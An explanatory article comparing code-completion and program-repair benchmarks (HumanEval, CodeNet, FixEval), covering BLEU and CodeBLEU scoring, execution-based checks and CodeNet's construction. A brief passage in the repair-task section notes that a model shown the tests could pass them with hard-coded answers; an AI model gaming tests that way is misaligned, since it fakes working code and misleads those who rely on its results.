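# Benchmarks for code completion and program repair: HumanEval, CodeNet and FixEval compared

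## What completion and repair benchmarks ask of a model

A code language model is a language model trained on source code to write or change programs. HumanEval, CodeNet and FixEval are three public collections of programming problems and programs that researchers use to train such models or measure how well they work. They date from 2021 and 2022, when the models were far weaker than they are now, and many researchers have since extended them, corrected them or questioned what they still measure.

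*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short, hand-written Python problems. The model receives the start of a function and a description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. It succeeds if the code passes a handful of tests.

*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) is two months older than HumanEval and much larger. It contains almost 14 million programs that people submitted to two programming-contest websites, AIZU and AtCoder, along with each site's ruling on whether the program was correct. The programs are in 55 languages, and the collection has no single task.

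*FixEval* (Haque, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) is a repair benchmark built from CodeNet's Java and Python programs. Each example pairs a rejected program with an accepted one by the same person. The model receives the rejected program and must produce a version that passes the contest's tests.

### The parts of a code benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives a widely used definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. According to *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), code benchmarks usually contain at least a prompt and a set of tests, and often include reference solutions and other data. Many older benchmarks had a reference solution but no tests.

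Benchmarks of different ages are easier to compare when separated into four parts. The task is what the model must produce. The context is everything the model is given, which may include a description, surrounding code, other files or an error report. The reference solution is the human-written answer stored with the problem. The check is the procedure for deciding whether the model's answer counts as correct.

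### One function as three tasks

The function `below_zero` comes from OpenAI's *HumanEval* data file. It takes a list of deposits and withdrawals on a bank account that starts empty, and returns True if the balance ever drops below zero and False if it never does. This is the reference solution (the comments after the hash signs are not in the original):

```python
def below_zero(operations: List[int]) -> bool:
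    # the English description stands here
    balance = 0              # the account starts empty
    for op in operations:    # take each transaction in turn
        balance += op
        if balance < 0:      # overdrawn?
            return True
    return False
```

In the completion task, the model receives the function's first line, called the signature, and a description below it, which Python programmers call a docstring. The signature specifies the function's name, its inputs and the type of its result. The docstring of `below_zero` ends with two worked examples: the list 1, 2, 3 should give False, and the list 1, 2, -4, 5 should give True. The function's body, from `balance = 0` downward, is missing. The model has to write it, but doesn't have to use the same lines as the reference solution.

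Completion can also mean filling a gap in existing code, which researchers call infilling. Suppose the line `if balance < 0:` is removed from a function. The model can use the code on both sides of the gap, and an indented `return True` followed by a less indented `return False` makes it fairly obvious that a condition is missing. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) describes uses for infilling in coding assistants, such as adding an import statement or finishing a half-written function.

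Infilling needs special training because a model that has only learned to continue text from left to right cannot use what comes after the gap. "Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle" addresses this by cutting a share of the training documents into three pieces and moving the middle piece to the end, so that the model learns to write the middle after reading both the beginning and the end. The paper tests this method on HumanEval's reference solutions with random stretches removed, and on an earlier set of tasks that removes whole lines.

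A repair task needs faulty code. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) planted a fault by hand in every HumanEval solution. In `below_zero`, they changed `balance < 0` to `balance == 0`, so the function still runs but checks whether the balance ever equals zero instead of whether it ever falls below zero. The model receives the whole faulty function and must return a corrected one. FixEval instead uses contestants' own failed attempts, which may contain several errors or rest on the wrong idea altogether, whereas a planted fault is a single error in otherwise correct code.

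A repair task changes considerably with the context the model is given. In the main version of the task set by Muennighoff and colleagues, the model gets the faulty function and its tests but no docstring. They also tried a variant with the docstring instead of the tests and found it generally easier, because a model can ignore the faulty code and write the function from the description, which is more or less completion.

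This repair task also includes the tests in the model's context, whereas the completion task hides them and uses them only for grading. A model that receives the tests could in principle pass them with a function that only returns hard-coded answers.

### Comparing with a reference, or running the code

Suppose a model completes `below_zero` by calling a library routine that produces the running totals and returning True if any of them is negative. This one-line answer is correct but has few words in common with the reference solution, while the faulty version with `== 0` differs from the reference by a single operator.

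A match-based check measures how closely the generated code resembles the reference solution. The strictest form requires the two texts to be identical. Looser forms count the short runs of words the two share, and some also compare the programs' grammatical structure. Almost any of these looser checks would rank the faulty `below_zero` above the correct one-liner. Chen and colleagues object more generally that a match-based score cannot account for the many different programs that do the same thing as the reference.

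An execution-based check runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, regardless of the code's wording. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, chose this approach for a benchmark of 10,000 problems from coding websites. They argue that code generation aims to produce a correct program and that text similarity does not reliably track correctness. Chen and colleagues add that programmers already judge code this way, since most organisations require new code to pass tests before they merge it.

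Testing code by running it requires someone to write or find tests, and to run programs of unknown quality without damaging the machine. For HumanEval, this meant building a sandbox, an environment from which a program cannot reach the host computer or the network. Comparing two texts requires neither tests nor a sandbox, which is probably why match-based checks have lasted. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes BLEU, a word-overlap score borrowed from machine translation, as still widely used for preliminary evaluation because it is simple, despite its known flaws on code.

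Passing a set of tests does not prove a program correct. The faulty version of `below_zero` fails four of OpenAI's six tests and passes two, so the check catches the fault but would have missed it with only those two tests. One of the two is the empty list. In the other, the balance touches zero early and goes negative only at the end, so the faulty function returns the right answer for the wrong reason.

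The reference solution is useful even when the model's output isn't compared with it. It shows that the problem can be solved and that the tests accept at least one program. Benchmark designers can also make tasks from it by removing code for the model to fill in or planting faults for the model to repair.

### Tests that call a function and tests that feed a program

A unit test, in the narrow sense, calls one function with given arguments and checks the value it returns. One of the six unit tests for `below_zero` checks that the function returns True for the list 1, 2, -4, 5, 6. The test is a line of Python, so it works only on a Python function. The function doesn't have to read input or print output.

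An input-output test runs a whole program on a text input and compares the text it prints with a stored answer. A contest version of the bank-account problem might put the number of transactions on one line and the amounts on the next, and require the program to print Yes or No. The program can fail by misreading the input or formatting the output incorrectly, even if its central idea is right. But the same tests work for every language, because only text goes in and out. This suits contest sites, where people submit programs in different languages.

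HumanEval uses unit tests and FixEval uses input-output tests. Hendrycks and colleagues had to support both because their source websites differed. They call problems with unit tests "call-based" and problems with input-output tests "standard input". *rStar-Coder* (2025), a later dataset of contest problems, keeps much the same division. Authors use these terms loosely, and Haque and colleagues call FixEval's input and output files "unit tests" even though each one tests a complete program.

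### Online judges and verdicts

An online judge is a website that sets programming problems, runs submitted programs on tests and returns a verdict, which is the judge's label for the submission. Wasik, Antczak and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications*, trace such systems back to Stanford University in 1961 and describe how they work in three steps:

1. Submission: the judge compiles the program, if its language requires that, and makes sure that it can run.
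2. Assessment: the judge runs the program on the problem's tests. A test consists of an input, usually a stored correct output, and limits on time and memory. If a problem has many right answers, a single stored output is not enough and the judge needs a rule for checking them.
3. Scoring: the judge combines the outcomes of the separate tests into one result.

The overall verdict is Accepted only if the program passes every test. Otherwise, most judges report only the first failure, so a program with the verdict Wrong Answer may also be too slow on a later test. Some contests, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, give partial credit for passing some of the tests. The International Collegiate Programming Contest marks each submission as either right or wrong.

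AtCoder, one of CodeNet's two source sites, explains its verdicts in its *Glossary*. The table lists the most common ones, with examples based on the contest version of `below_zero`.

| Verdict | Meaning | What might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The program passed all the tests | A running total and the comparison `< 0` |
| Wrong Answer | The program's output is incorrect | The comparison `== 0` |
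| Time Limit Exceeded | The program did not finish in the time allowed | Adding up the list again from the start after every transaction, on a very long list |
| Compilation Error | The program failed to compile | A missing semicolon in a Java version |
| Runtime Error | An error occurred while the program ran | Reading past the end of the list |

A verdict therefore covers more than whether the output is right, since a judge also rejects a program that would give the correct answer too late. Contestants learn the type of failure but not usually which input caused it, so they make an educated guess, change the program and submit again. Haque and colleagues give the example of a user who receives Wrong Answer twice, then Time Limit Exceeded, then Accepted. Such a history is valuable for studying repair because it contains three real faulty programs, each with a label, and a working program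 by the same author.

### Dataset and benchmark

CodeNet holds millions of such submissions, but that does not make it a benchmark. A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring so that different groups' results are comparable, whereas a dataset only provides material for making tests. *Sionna Bench* (2026), which concerns wireless communications, makes the same distinction: a raw dataset supplies only the sample of tasks, and a benchmark also needs a comparison to make and a measure of performance.

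Puri and colleagues call CodeNet a dataset and invite users to build their own benchmarks from it, as they did themselves in a few cases. One researcher could use it to predict from a program's text which error it will produce, and another to translate C++ into Java. Their scores would not be comparable, so a score "on CodeNet" means little without the name of the task.

To build FixEval from CodeNet, Haque and colleagues had to choose the languages, pair buggy programs with correct ones, divide the problems between training and testing, match them with test files from AtCoder, and decide on the scores. HumanEval needed no such conversion because it was written as a test.

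Code benchmarks have since multiplied. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 672 of them from 2014 to 2025 in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*. Code generation was the most common task, with 235 benchmarks, and the number of new repair benchmarks rose from 22 in 2024 to 33 in 2025. Of the benchmarks surveyed, 46% had no quality check, and about 80% did not account for contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data.

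For every benchmark, it helps to know how its problems were made, whether it runs the code, and what context it gives the model. If the problems were published earlier, a model may have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, which already held solutions to many published problems. Running the code allows a benchmark to accept correct answers that are written in an unusual way. The context determines which skill the score reflects. HumanEval gives the model a description and a function signature, while FixEval's execution tests gave it a faulty program and that program's verdict. Neither supplies the other files of a software project, which a working programmer would normally have to read.

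## Before 2021: scoring generated code against a reference text

In the late 2010s, researchers who trained neural networks to write code borrowed much of their method from machine translation. They treated a description and a program, or a faulty program and its correction, as the same message in two languages. They also adopted BLEU, the standard automatic score for machine translation. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists nine papers on code generation from 2016 to 2020, eight of which used BLEU.

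The available data also limited how researchers could score code. GitHub held millions of programs and corrections that could serve as reference solutions, but the fragments researchers took from it rarely came with runnable tests. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) blame the lack of tests in most datasets for the field's reliance on scores that measure only how similar two programs look.

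### Exact match and BLEU

Exact match is the share of a model's answers that have the same tokens (the words, numbers and symbols that make up code) in the same order as the reference solution. An identical answer is as good as the reference, so exact match rarely accepts a wrong program. But it rejects every correct program that is written differently. Kulal and colleagues give the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which do the same thing when `b` is a true-or-false value.

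BLEU gives partial credit for runs of tokens that the answer shares with the reference. A run of n tokens is called an n-gram, and the precision p_n is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs there, so a model gains nothing by repeating a correct word. The usual version takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four tokens and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

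```
BLEU = BP × exp( (log p_1 + log p_2 + log p_3 + log p_4) / 4 )

BP = 1              if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r
```

Here c is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply them by 100. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short answers. If the reference is `return a + b`, the answer `return a` has perfect precision for single tokens and pairs. It is half as long as the reference, so the penalty cuts its score to e^(−1), or about 0.37.

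One wrong answer to the same problem is `return a - b`, and one correct answer is `return sum((a, b))`. This calculation uses only single tokens and pairs to keep the arithmetic short.

| | `return a - b` (wrong) | `return sum((a, b))` (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 4 | 9 |
| Matching single tokens | 3 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| Matching pairs | 1 of 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0 |

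Both answers share `return`, `a` and `b` with the reference, but only the wrong one also shares a pair, `return a`. The wrong answer scores the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, which is 0.50. The correct answer scores zero because a single precision of zero makes the geometric mean zero. If all four run lengths were used, the wrong answer would also score zero, since it shares no run of three tokens with the reference. Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before taking the mean, which avoids most such zeros, but the same kind of answer still benefits.

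### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair BLEU by taking the structure of code into account. CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four parts:

- BLEU itself.
- Weighted token match: the precision for single tokens, with the language's keywords, such as `return`, counting five times as much as other tokens.
- Syntax match: a parser turns each program into a tree that represents its grammatical structure. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the answer's tree, ignoring the leaves, where the names are.
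- Data-flow match: a graph records which variable gets its value from which other variable. The score is the share of the reference's links that also occur in the answer.

In their worked examples, Ren and colleagues give each part a weight of 0.25. After trying seven combinations, they recommend 0.1 for each of the first two parts and 0.4 each for syntax and data flow, because the resulting score agreed better with programmers' ratings.

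One of their examples is a function that should return the mean of a list but returns the wrong variable. It has a BLEU score of 95 and a perfect syntax match, and only the data-flow score reflects the mistake. In another example, a correct program differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. Its BLEU score is about 76, while its CodeBLEU score, with equal weights, is 88.

However, CodeBLEU would still give `return a - b` a high score. Without their leaves, the syntax trees for subtraction and addition have the same shape, and both results depend on the same two variables. Inside a function that takes `a` and `b`, the wrong answer would therefore get full marks for syntax and data flow, which add up to 0.8 out of 1 with the recommended weights. CodeBLEU has the same weakness with the faulty `below_zero`, which uses `==` in place of `<`.

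### Agreement with programmers' ratings

To test CodeBLEU, Ren and colleagues asked ten programmers to rate generated code from 1 to 5. The code came from three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. CodeBLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.977 for writing Java, 0.970 for translation and 0.979 for bug fixing, compared with 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923 for BLEU.

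These differences are weak evidence, since each correlation rests on only three or four systems. BLEU's reported correlation of 0.923 on bug fixing also appears to be a mistake. The scores elsewhere in the paper give about 0.98, which would eliminate CodeBLEU's lead on that task. Exact match had the highest correlation on bug fixing, at 0.999. Ren and colleagues explain that a small bug usually has only one obvious fix, and that the raters judged the answers against that fix.

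A metric can also correlate highly with human ratings even when its scores are at a very different level. All three bug-fixing systems had BLEU scores above 90 out of 100, but the programmers gave them average ratings between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov ran a more careful comparison of six automatic scores, including BLEU and CodeBLEU. They had developers rate code from 0 to 4. Twelve developers rated Python snippets, most of them one line long, written to answer Stack Overflow questions, and four rated Python classes that describe cards in the game Hearthstone. The researchers had only a few real models to compare, so they created artificial ones by replacing some of a model's answers with others that the developers had rated higher or lower.

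On the Stack Overflow questions, a gap of less than five points out of 100 was too small to identify the better model with 95% certainty, whichever of the six scores was used. On the Hearthstone classes, which are built much alike, a gap of two points was enough. ChrF, which counts shared runs of characters, worked better than BLEU or CodeBLEU. According to Evtikhiev and Sokolov, recent papers had claimed that one model was better than another based on minimal differences, so some published rankings from this period are probably meaningless. They also cite an earlier study of code translation by Tran and colleagues, in which the correlation between BLEU and human judgement was only 0.583.

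### Completion data: Py150 and CodeXGLUE

Py150 is a collection of 150,000 Python files from GitHub, 100,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes it in a suite of 14 datasets covering ten tasks, and uses it for two kinds of code completion. In one, the model predicts the next token from everything before it. In the other, it finishes a randomly chosen line, with at least 15% of the file as context. For the 10,000 line problems, the model receives 489 tokens and has to produce between six and seven, on average.

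In one example, the code breaks off after `for ind, (F_s_ind, feature) in`, and the stored ending is `enumerate(zip(F_s, bebf_features)):`. A completion that wrapped the `zip` call in `list()` would behave identically but fail exact match.

Lu and colleagues therefore also report edit similarity, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the reference. They argue that it measures how much work a developer would have left. Their best model completed about 40% of the Python lines exactly and averaged about 70 out of 100 on edit similarity. This is a fairly sensible use of text comparison, because a developer halfway through a line usually has a particular ending in mind, and six or seven tokens leave limited room for alternatives.

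### Repair data: Bugs2Fix, Review4Repair and TFix

Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, built the dataset that later work calls Bugs2Fix. They proceeded as follows:

1. They searched public GitHub activity from March 2011 to October 2017 for changes whose message contained "fix" or "solve" together with a word such as "bug" or "error". This gave about 10 million changes. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 384 and judged 97.6% of them to be real bug fixes.
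2. They kept changes to Java code that affected at most five files, which left 787,178. From these they took the old and new version of every changed method (Java's term for a function), about 2.3 million pairs.
3. They replaced most names and values with placeholders such as VAR_1, because the networks of the time could not handle a huge vocabulary. They left 272 very common ones, such as `i` and `size`, as they were.
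4. They discarded methods longer than 100 tokens and, after further filtering, had 58,350 pairs of up to 50 tokens and 65,455 longer ones.

Tufano and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if it was identical to the developer's. With one attempt per bug, the models repaired 9% of the shorter methods and 3% of the longer ones. With 50 attempts, the figures rose to 50% and 29%, though a developer would then have to find the right patch among 50. The real success rate could be higher, since a correct patch that differed from the developer's counted as a failure. Tufano and colleagues did not check whether the patches compiled, which would have meant downloading thousands of projects and dealing with their different build systems.

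For Bugs2Fix, Lu and colleagues included a baseline that returns the faulty method unchanged. On the shorter methods it had a BLEU score of 78.06, higher than any of the three trained models, even though it fixed none of the bugs. The best model scored 77.42 and fixed 16.4% of the bugs by exact match. On the longer methods the best model beat the baseline, but by less than 0.2 points. A typical fix changes only a few tokens, so the faulty program already resembles the reference closely, and every change a model makes risks lowering its score. Haque and colleagues later found that copying the input also did well on FixEval's text-based scores.

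*Review4Repair* (2020) adds a code reviewer's comment to the context, so the model gets some explanation of what is wrong. Haque and colleagues report that the dataset has 55,060 Java examples for training and 2,961 for evaluation, but no tests.

*TFix* (Berabi, He and colleagues, 2021) also treats repair as turning one text into another. Its data consists of JavaScript programs with 52 types of error reported by a static analyser, a tool that looks for mistakes without running the code. Berabi and colleagues report that their model fixed the error in 67% of cases. Haque and colleagues describe both TFix and BIFI as relying on text-overlap scores, but this is wrong for BIFI, whose evaluation used a parser and a compiler.

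### Counting a program as fixed once it compiles

A compiler or parser can check code without tests or a reference solution. DeepFix, a dataset that Gupta and colleagues published in 2017, contains about 7,000 C programs by students on an introductory course, none of which compile. The programs average 25 lines, and a repair succeeds if the repaired program compiles.

In *Break-It-Fix-It* (BIFI), Yasunaga and Liang (2021) added a larger dataset, GitHub-Python, with 38,000 short Python snippets that have syntax errors and 3 million that don't. A repair succeeds if Python's parser accepts the result and it differs from the original by fewer than five tokens. Without that limit, a model could delete whatever it failed to repair. The parser doesn't check what the code does, so it accepts both `return a + b` and `return a - b`. Yasunaga and Liang want repairs to preserve the program's meaning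 but acknowledge that they have no automatic way to ensure it.

This weak check can also produce training data. BIFI uses two models, a fixer and a breaker. The fixer first learns from good code with random damage. It then tries to repair real broken snippets, and the researchers keep each repair that passes the parser, paired with its broken original. The breaker trains on these pairs in reverse and learns to damage good code the way people do, which gives the fixer more realistic examples.

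Two rounds of this raised the share of repaired snippets from 62.0% to 90.5% on GitHub-Python and from 66.1% to 71.7% on DeepFix. Further training on random damage alone reached only 63.3% on GitHub-Python. Artificial errors were a poor substitute for real ones. For example, people forget a parenthesis about ten times more often inside other parentheses than elsewhere, a pattern that random deletion doesn't reproduce.

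### Older repair benchmarks that ran tests

Researchers on program repair had been running tests for years. Many early repair tools generated large numbers of candidate patches, ran the program's tests on each, and kept those that passed, although many of these patches merely fitted the tests. Such tools could not work without tests, but most needed little or no training data. Their benchmarks look very different from the datasets for neural networks:

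| Benchmark | Material | Size | A repair succeeds if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs2Fix | Java methods from GitHub | 123,805 pairs | equals the developer's fix |
| GitHub-Python | Python snippets from GitHub | 38,000 faulty snippets | parses, with under five tokens changed |
| DeepFix | Students' C programs | About 7,000 faulty programs | compiles |
| IntroClass | Students' C programs for six assignments | 998 bugs | passes the tests |
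| Defects4J | Five open-source Java programs | 357 bugs in the first release | passes the tests |
| ManyBugs | Nine large open-source C programs | 185 bugs | passes the tests |
| QuixBugs | Small classic algorithms in Python and Java | 40 programs, each with a one-line bug | passes the tests |

A few hundred bugs are enough to compare search tools but not to train a neural network. The shorter half of Bugs2Fix alone has 46,680 training examples. Haque and colleagues make the same point by comparing lines of code. QuixBugs has 1,034 and Defects4J has 321,000, while FixEval has 115 million.

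The benchmarks with tests stayed small because, for each real bug, someone has to recover the right version of the project, get it to build, and find a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Skipping these steps let Tufano and colleagues collect thousands of times as many fixes, but they ended up with isolated methods that nobody could run.

### The case for comparing text

Text comparison needs no tests, sandbox, compiler, libraries or build environment. It takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training, and it works on code that cannot run, such as half a line or a single method from a large project. Ren and colleagues similarly object to execution because it has to be set up separately for each programming language and takes computing power.

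Tests were also of limited use while models were very weak. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, solved 3 of 5,000 problems when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on APPS. If nearly every model scores close to zero, tests cannot show which is better, but text scores still vary. Evtikhiev and Sokolov were still making this argument in 2022 and added that each new setting would need its own carefully built tests.

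The argument about cost and missing build environments still applies, particularly to completing single lines. The argument from weak models stopped applying as the models improved. A spread of scores is useful only if better models score higher, and the copying baseline on Bugs2Fix gives good reason to doubt that they do.

### SPoC and APPS: early tests for generated programs

Programming contests made it possible to score code by running it, because contest problems come with tests and thousands of people have solved them. Kulal and colleagues collected 18,356 C++ programs for 677 of the easiest problems on the contest site Codeforces. They paid 59 people to describe each line in plain English, for example "read n" for a line that reads a number. The model has to turn these descriptions back into a program that passes every test, including some hidden from the model, with an average of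 38.6 tests per problem.

Kulal and colleagues also used the visible tests to search for a better answer. The model's first translation succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the success rate rose to 44.7% when the system could compile and try up to 100 combinations of alternative lines. A text score could not have guided this search, because the reference solution isn't available when the model is in use.

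APPS gives the model only a problem statement, averaging 293 words, with no line-by-line help. Its problems come with 131,777 tests and 232,421 human solutions. Having both let Hendrycks and colleagues check directly whether BLEU tracks correctness. They compared each generated program with every human solution to the problem and kept the highest score, which gives BLEU about as favorable a test as possible.

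BLEU could still rise as correctness fell. The average BLEU score of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.3 on competition problems, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to zero. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters had higher BLEU scores than GPT-Neo on the two harder levels, although it solved fewer problems at the middle level and neither model solved any competition problems. Chen and colleagues later compared BLEU scores with test results on HumanEval and found that BLEU did not reliably distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones there either.

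Some problems in APPS have only two tests, and if the answer is just "YES" or "NO", a program can pass both by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked the 12 GPT-Neo programs that had passed such two-test problems and found that 8 were wrong.

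## May 2021: CodeNet, a collection of judged contest submissions

Contest websites had been testing people's programs for years and publishing the outcomes. In May 2021, IBM released CodeNet, which gathers these outcomes for 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems. *Project CodeNet*, the guide that accompanied the files, compares the collection to ImageNet, the set of labelled pictures that transformed computer vision. It suggests using CodeNet for code search and translation between programming languages, as well as automatic correction.

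### Collection and contents

Puri and colleagues downloaded the records of AIZU, the online judge of the University of Aizu in Japan, through an interface it provides. AtCoder had no such interface, so they copied the problems, submissions and metadata from its web pages. They kept only public, non-empty submissions with consistent metadata, merged the two sources by hand into one format, and replaced the identifiers of users, problems and submissions with random numbers. Each user keeps the same number, so researchers can still follow one person's attempts at a problem.

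The judges accepted 53.6% of the submissions and marked 29.5% as wrong answers. The other 16.9% have another status, such as Time Limit Exceeded, Runtime Error or Compile Error. The submissions span 55 languages, but C++ accounts for 57% of them and six languages for 95%.

Each submission is a single file containing a complete program, with a metadata record. IBM Research gives this one as an example, for an AIZU problem called "List of Top 3 Hills":

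| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Submission, problem and user | s300682070, p00001, u558442027 |
| Date | 28 November 2016 (stored as a count of seconds) |
| Language | JavaScript |
| Verdict | Accepted |
| Running time | 60 milliseconds (the problem allows 1,000) |
| Memory | 15,496 kilobytes (the problem allows 131,072) |
| Size of the program | 219 bytes |
| Tests passed | 4 of 4 |

Only AIZU supplies the last field, so the record of an AtCoder submission with the verdict Wrong Answer doesn't show whether the program failed one test or all of them.

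### Near-duplicates and identical problems

Contestants copy from each other and resubmit programs with tiny changes. If one copy ends up in the training data and another in the test data, a model can score well through memorization. IBM Research cites Miltiadis Allamanis, who found that duplicates can inflate scores by as much as 100%.

To find near-duplicates, Puri and colleagues split each program into tokens, dropped the comments and preprocessor directives, and compared programs by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of tokens that two programs share, divided by the number that occur in either. They calculated it once with each distinct token counted a single time (the set version) and once with repetitions included (the multiset version):

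```
set version:       J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

multiset version:  J = Σ min(a_t, b_t) / Σ max(a_t, b_t)
```

A and B are the sets of distinct tokens in the two programs, and a_t and b_t are the numbers of times token t occurs in each. The thresholds for a near-duplicate are 0.9 for the set version and 0.8 for the multiset version.

The function `below_zero`, without its description, has 33 tokens, 24 of them distinct. If `<` is changed to `==`, the two versions share 23 of the 25 distinct tokens that occur in either. The table compares this change with two harmless ones.

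| Change to `below_zero` | Set version | Multiset version | Near-duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `==` | 23/25 = 0.92 | 32/34 = 0.94 | Yes |
| `balance` gets a new name | 23/25 = 0.92 | 30/36 = 0.83 | Yes |
| `balance` and `op` both get new names | 22/26 = 0.85 | 28/38 = 0.74 | No |

So a faulty program and its correction can easily be near-duplicates, and anyone building a repair benchmark has to keep both instead of discarding one. But someone who copies a program this short can escape detection by renaming two variables. The measure also ignores token order.

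Whole problems can be duplicates too, since the judges gathered them over decades. Puri and colleagues first used a standard utility to find identical problem descriptions. They then counted the near-duplicate programs between each pair of problems, linked pairs whose count exceeded a threshold, and read the descriptions in each linked cluster to check that the problems were the same. POJ-104, an older and widely used collection of contest programs, contains at least one duplicate pair, problems 26 and 62.

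IBM left duplicates in the full collection. Users who draw their own samples have to filter out the duplicates with lists that IBM supplies.

### What users can run

CodeNet includes sample inputs and outputs for 98.5% of its submissions but only 51% of its problems, because the problems without samples have far fewer submissions. The figures imply an average of about 6,600 submissions for each of the roughly 2,070 problems with samples, and about 105 for each of the other 1,990 or so. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also describes the collection as very uneven, with between 0 and 27,000 solutions per problem.

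IBM Research's *Kickstarting AI for Code*, which announced the dataset, gives a different figure: samples for over half of the problems, "i.e., seven million code samples". Seven million is half of 14 million, so the figure probably comes from assuming that submissions were spread evenly over the problems.

The samples come from the problem descriptions, where they show contestants what the input and output look like, and are not the tests used to judge submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, explains that contestants try their programs on the small examples in the description, then submit them to a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* that CodeNet has about four test cases per problem. Haque and colleagues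 later collected AtCoder tests for FixEval, which average 24 or 25 per problem in its validation and test sets.

A user can therefore compile a CodeNet program, run it on the sample and compare the output, but cannot reproduce the judge's verdict from the files. Many programs marked Wrong Answer presumably pass the sample, since contestants had good reason to check it before submitting. Code that a model writes can also pass the sample and still be wrong. If the only sample for a contest version of `below_zero` were the list 1, 2, 3, the faulty program with `==` would pass, because the balance never returns to zero.

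The stored verdicts are better evidence of a program's correctness than the samples, but some are wrong. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues had a coding agent write new tests for 106 AtCoder problems and ran them on 20,375 accepted C++ programs from CodeNet. They confirmed that 589 of the programs, or 2.9%, were wrong.

### The four benchmarks and their baselines

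Puri and colleagues extracted four smaller benchmarks from the collection. C++1000 has 1,000 problems with 500 programs each. C++1400 has 1,400 problems, Python800 has 800 and Java250 has 250, all with 300 programs per problem. All four leave out near-duplicates, duplicate problems and programs with a lot of code that never runs.

The first experiment tested how well models could classify programs by the problem they were written for. The simplest model used only how often certain keywords and operators occurred. Others used the sequence of tokens or the program's syntax tree. C-BERT was a language model already trained on C projects from GitHub. The figures are percentages of programs classified correctly.

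| Method | Java250 | Python800 | C++1000 | C++1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of keywords and operators | 71.0 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Convolutional network on tokens in order | 89.5 | 87.5 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| C-BERT | 97.4 | 97.1 | 93.8 | 91.8 |
| Best graph network on syntax trees | 93.3 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 |

Random guessing on C++1400 would be right 0.07% of the time, so even the counts of keywords and operators help a great deal in identifying which problem a program was written for. C-BERT did worse on C++ than on Java or Python, even though it had been trained on C, which is much closer to C++. Puri and colleagues suspect this is because many C++ contestants paste the same constants and data structures into everything they submit, often without using them.

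The second experiment tested whether models could tell if two programs solve the same problem. Half the pairs matched, and a network that read the tokens in order classified 89.7% of pairs correctly on Java250 and 96.6% on C++1400. In a harder version, the task was to rank programs by similarity, with solutions to the same problem first, using problems absent from training. On a scale from 0 to 1, a neural network called MISIM scored between 0.64 and 0.78, and a method with hand-written rules scored below 0.2.

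These ranking scores depend heavily on the size of the test. On Java250, one model scored 0.985 with four problems and five solutions per problem, but 0.780 with ten problems and 300 solutions per problem.

Puri and colleagues also used the similarity task to check whether cleaning their data had helped. They trained MISIM separately on C++1000 and on GCJ-297, a set of programs from Google's Code Jam contests, then tested both versions on POJ-104. The version trained on GCJ-297 scored 10% higher on validation data from its own collection but 12% lower on POJ-104. Half of the programs in GCJ-297 belong to just 20 problems, and Puri and colleagues attribute the result partly to this imbalance and partly to their own removal of duplicates. The comparison is a good argument for a balanced dataset, though it cannot separate the effect of balance from that of removing duplicates.

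None of these models generated code, and a model could do well at either task without being able to distinguish a correct program from a faulty one.

### Guessing one hidden token

In the experiment closest to code completion, a model predicts one hidden token in a C++ program. Puri and colleagues trained the model on 100 programs from each problem in C++1000 and tested it on another 100. Its first prediction was correct 91.04% of the time, and the correct token was among its top five predictions 99.35% of the time.

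The task is much easier than it sounds, because the vocabulary has only 442 tokens. These include C++'s keywords, 280 function names from common libraries, some standard identifiers and punctuation, and the numbers 0 and 1. Five catch-all tokens stand for everything else: one for all ordinary identifiers, one for other numbers, and one each for remaining operators, characters and strings. For example, the line

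```cpp
for (i = 0; i < strlen(s); i++) {}
```

becomes

```
for ( id = 0 ; id < strlen ( id ) ; id operator ) { }
```

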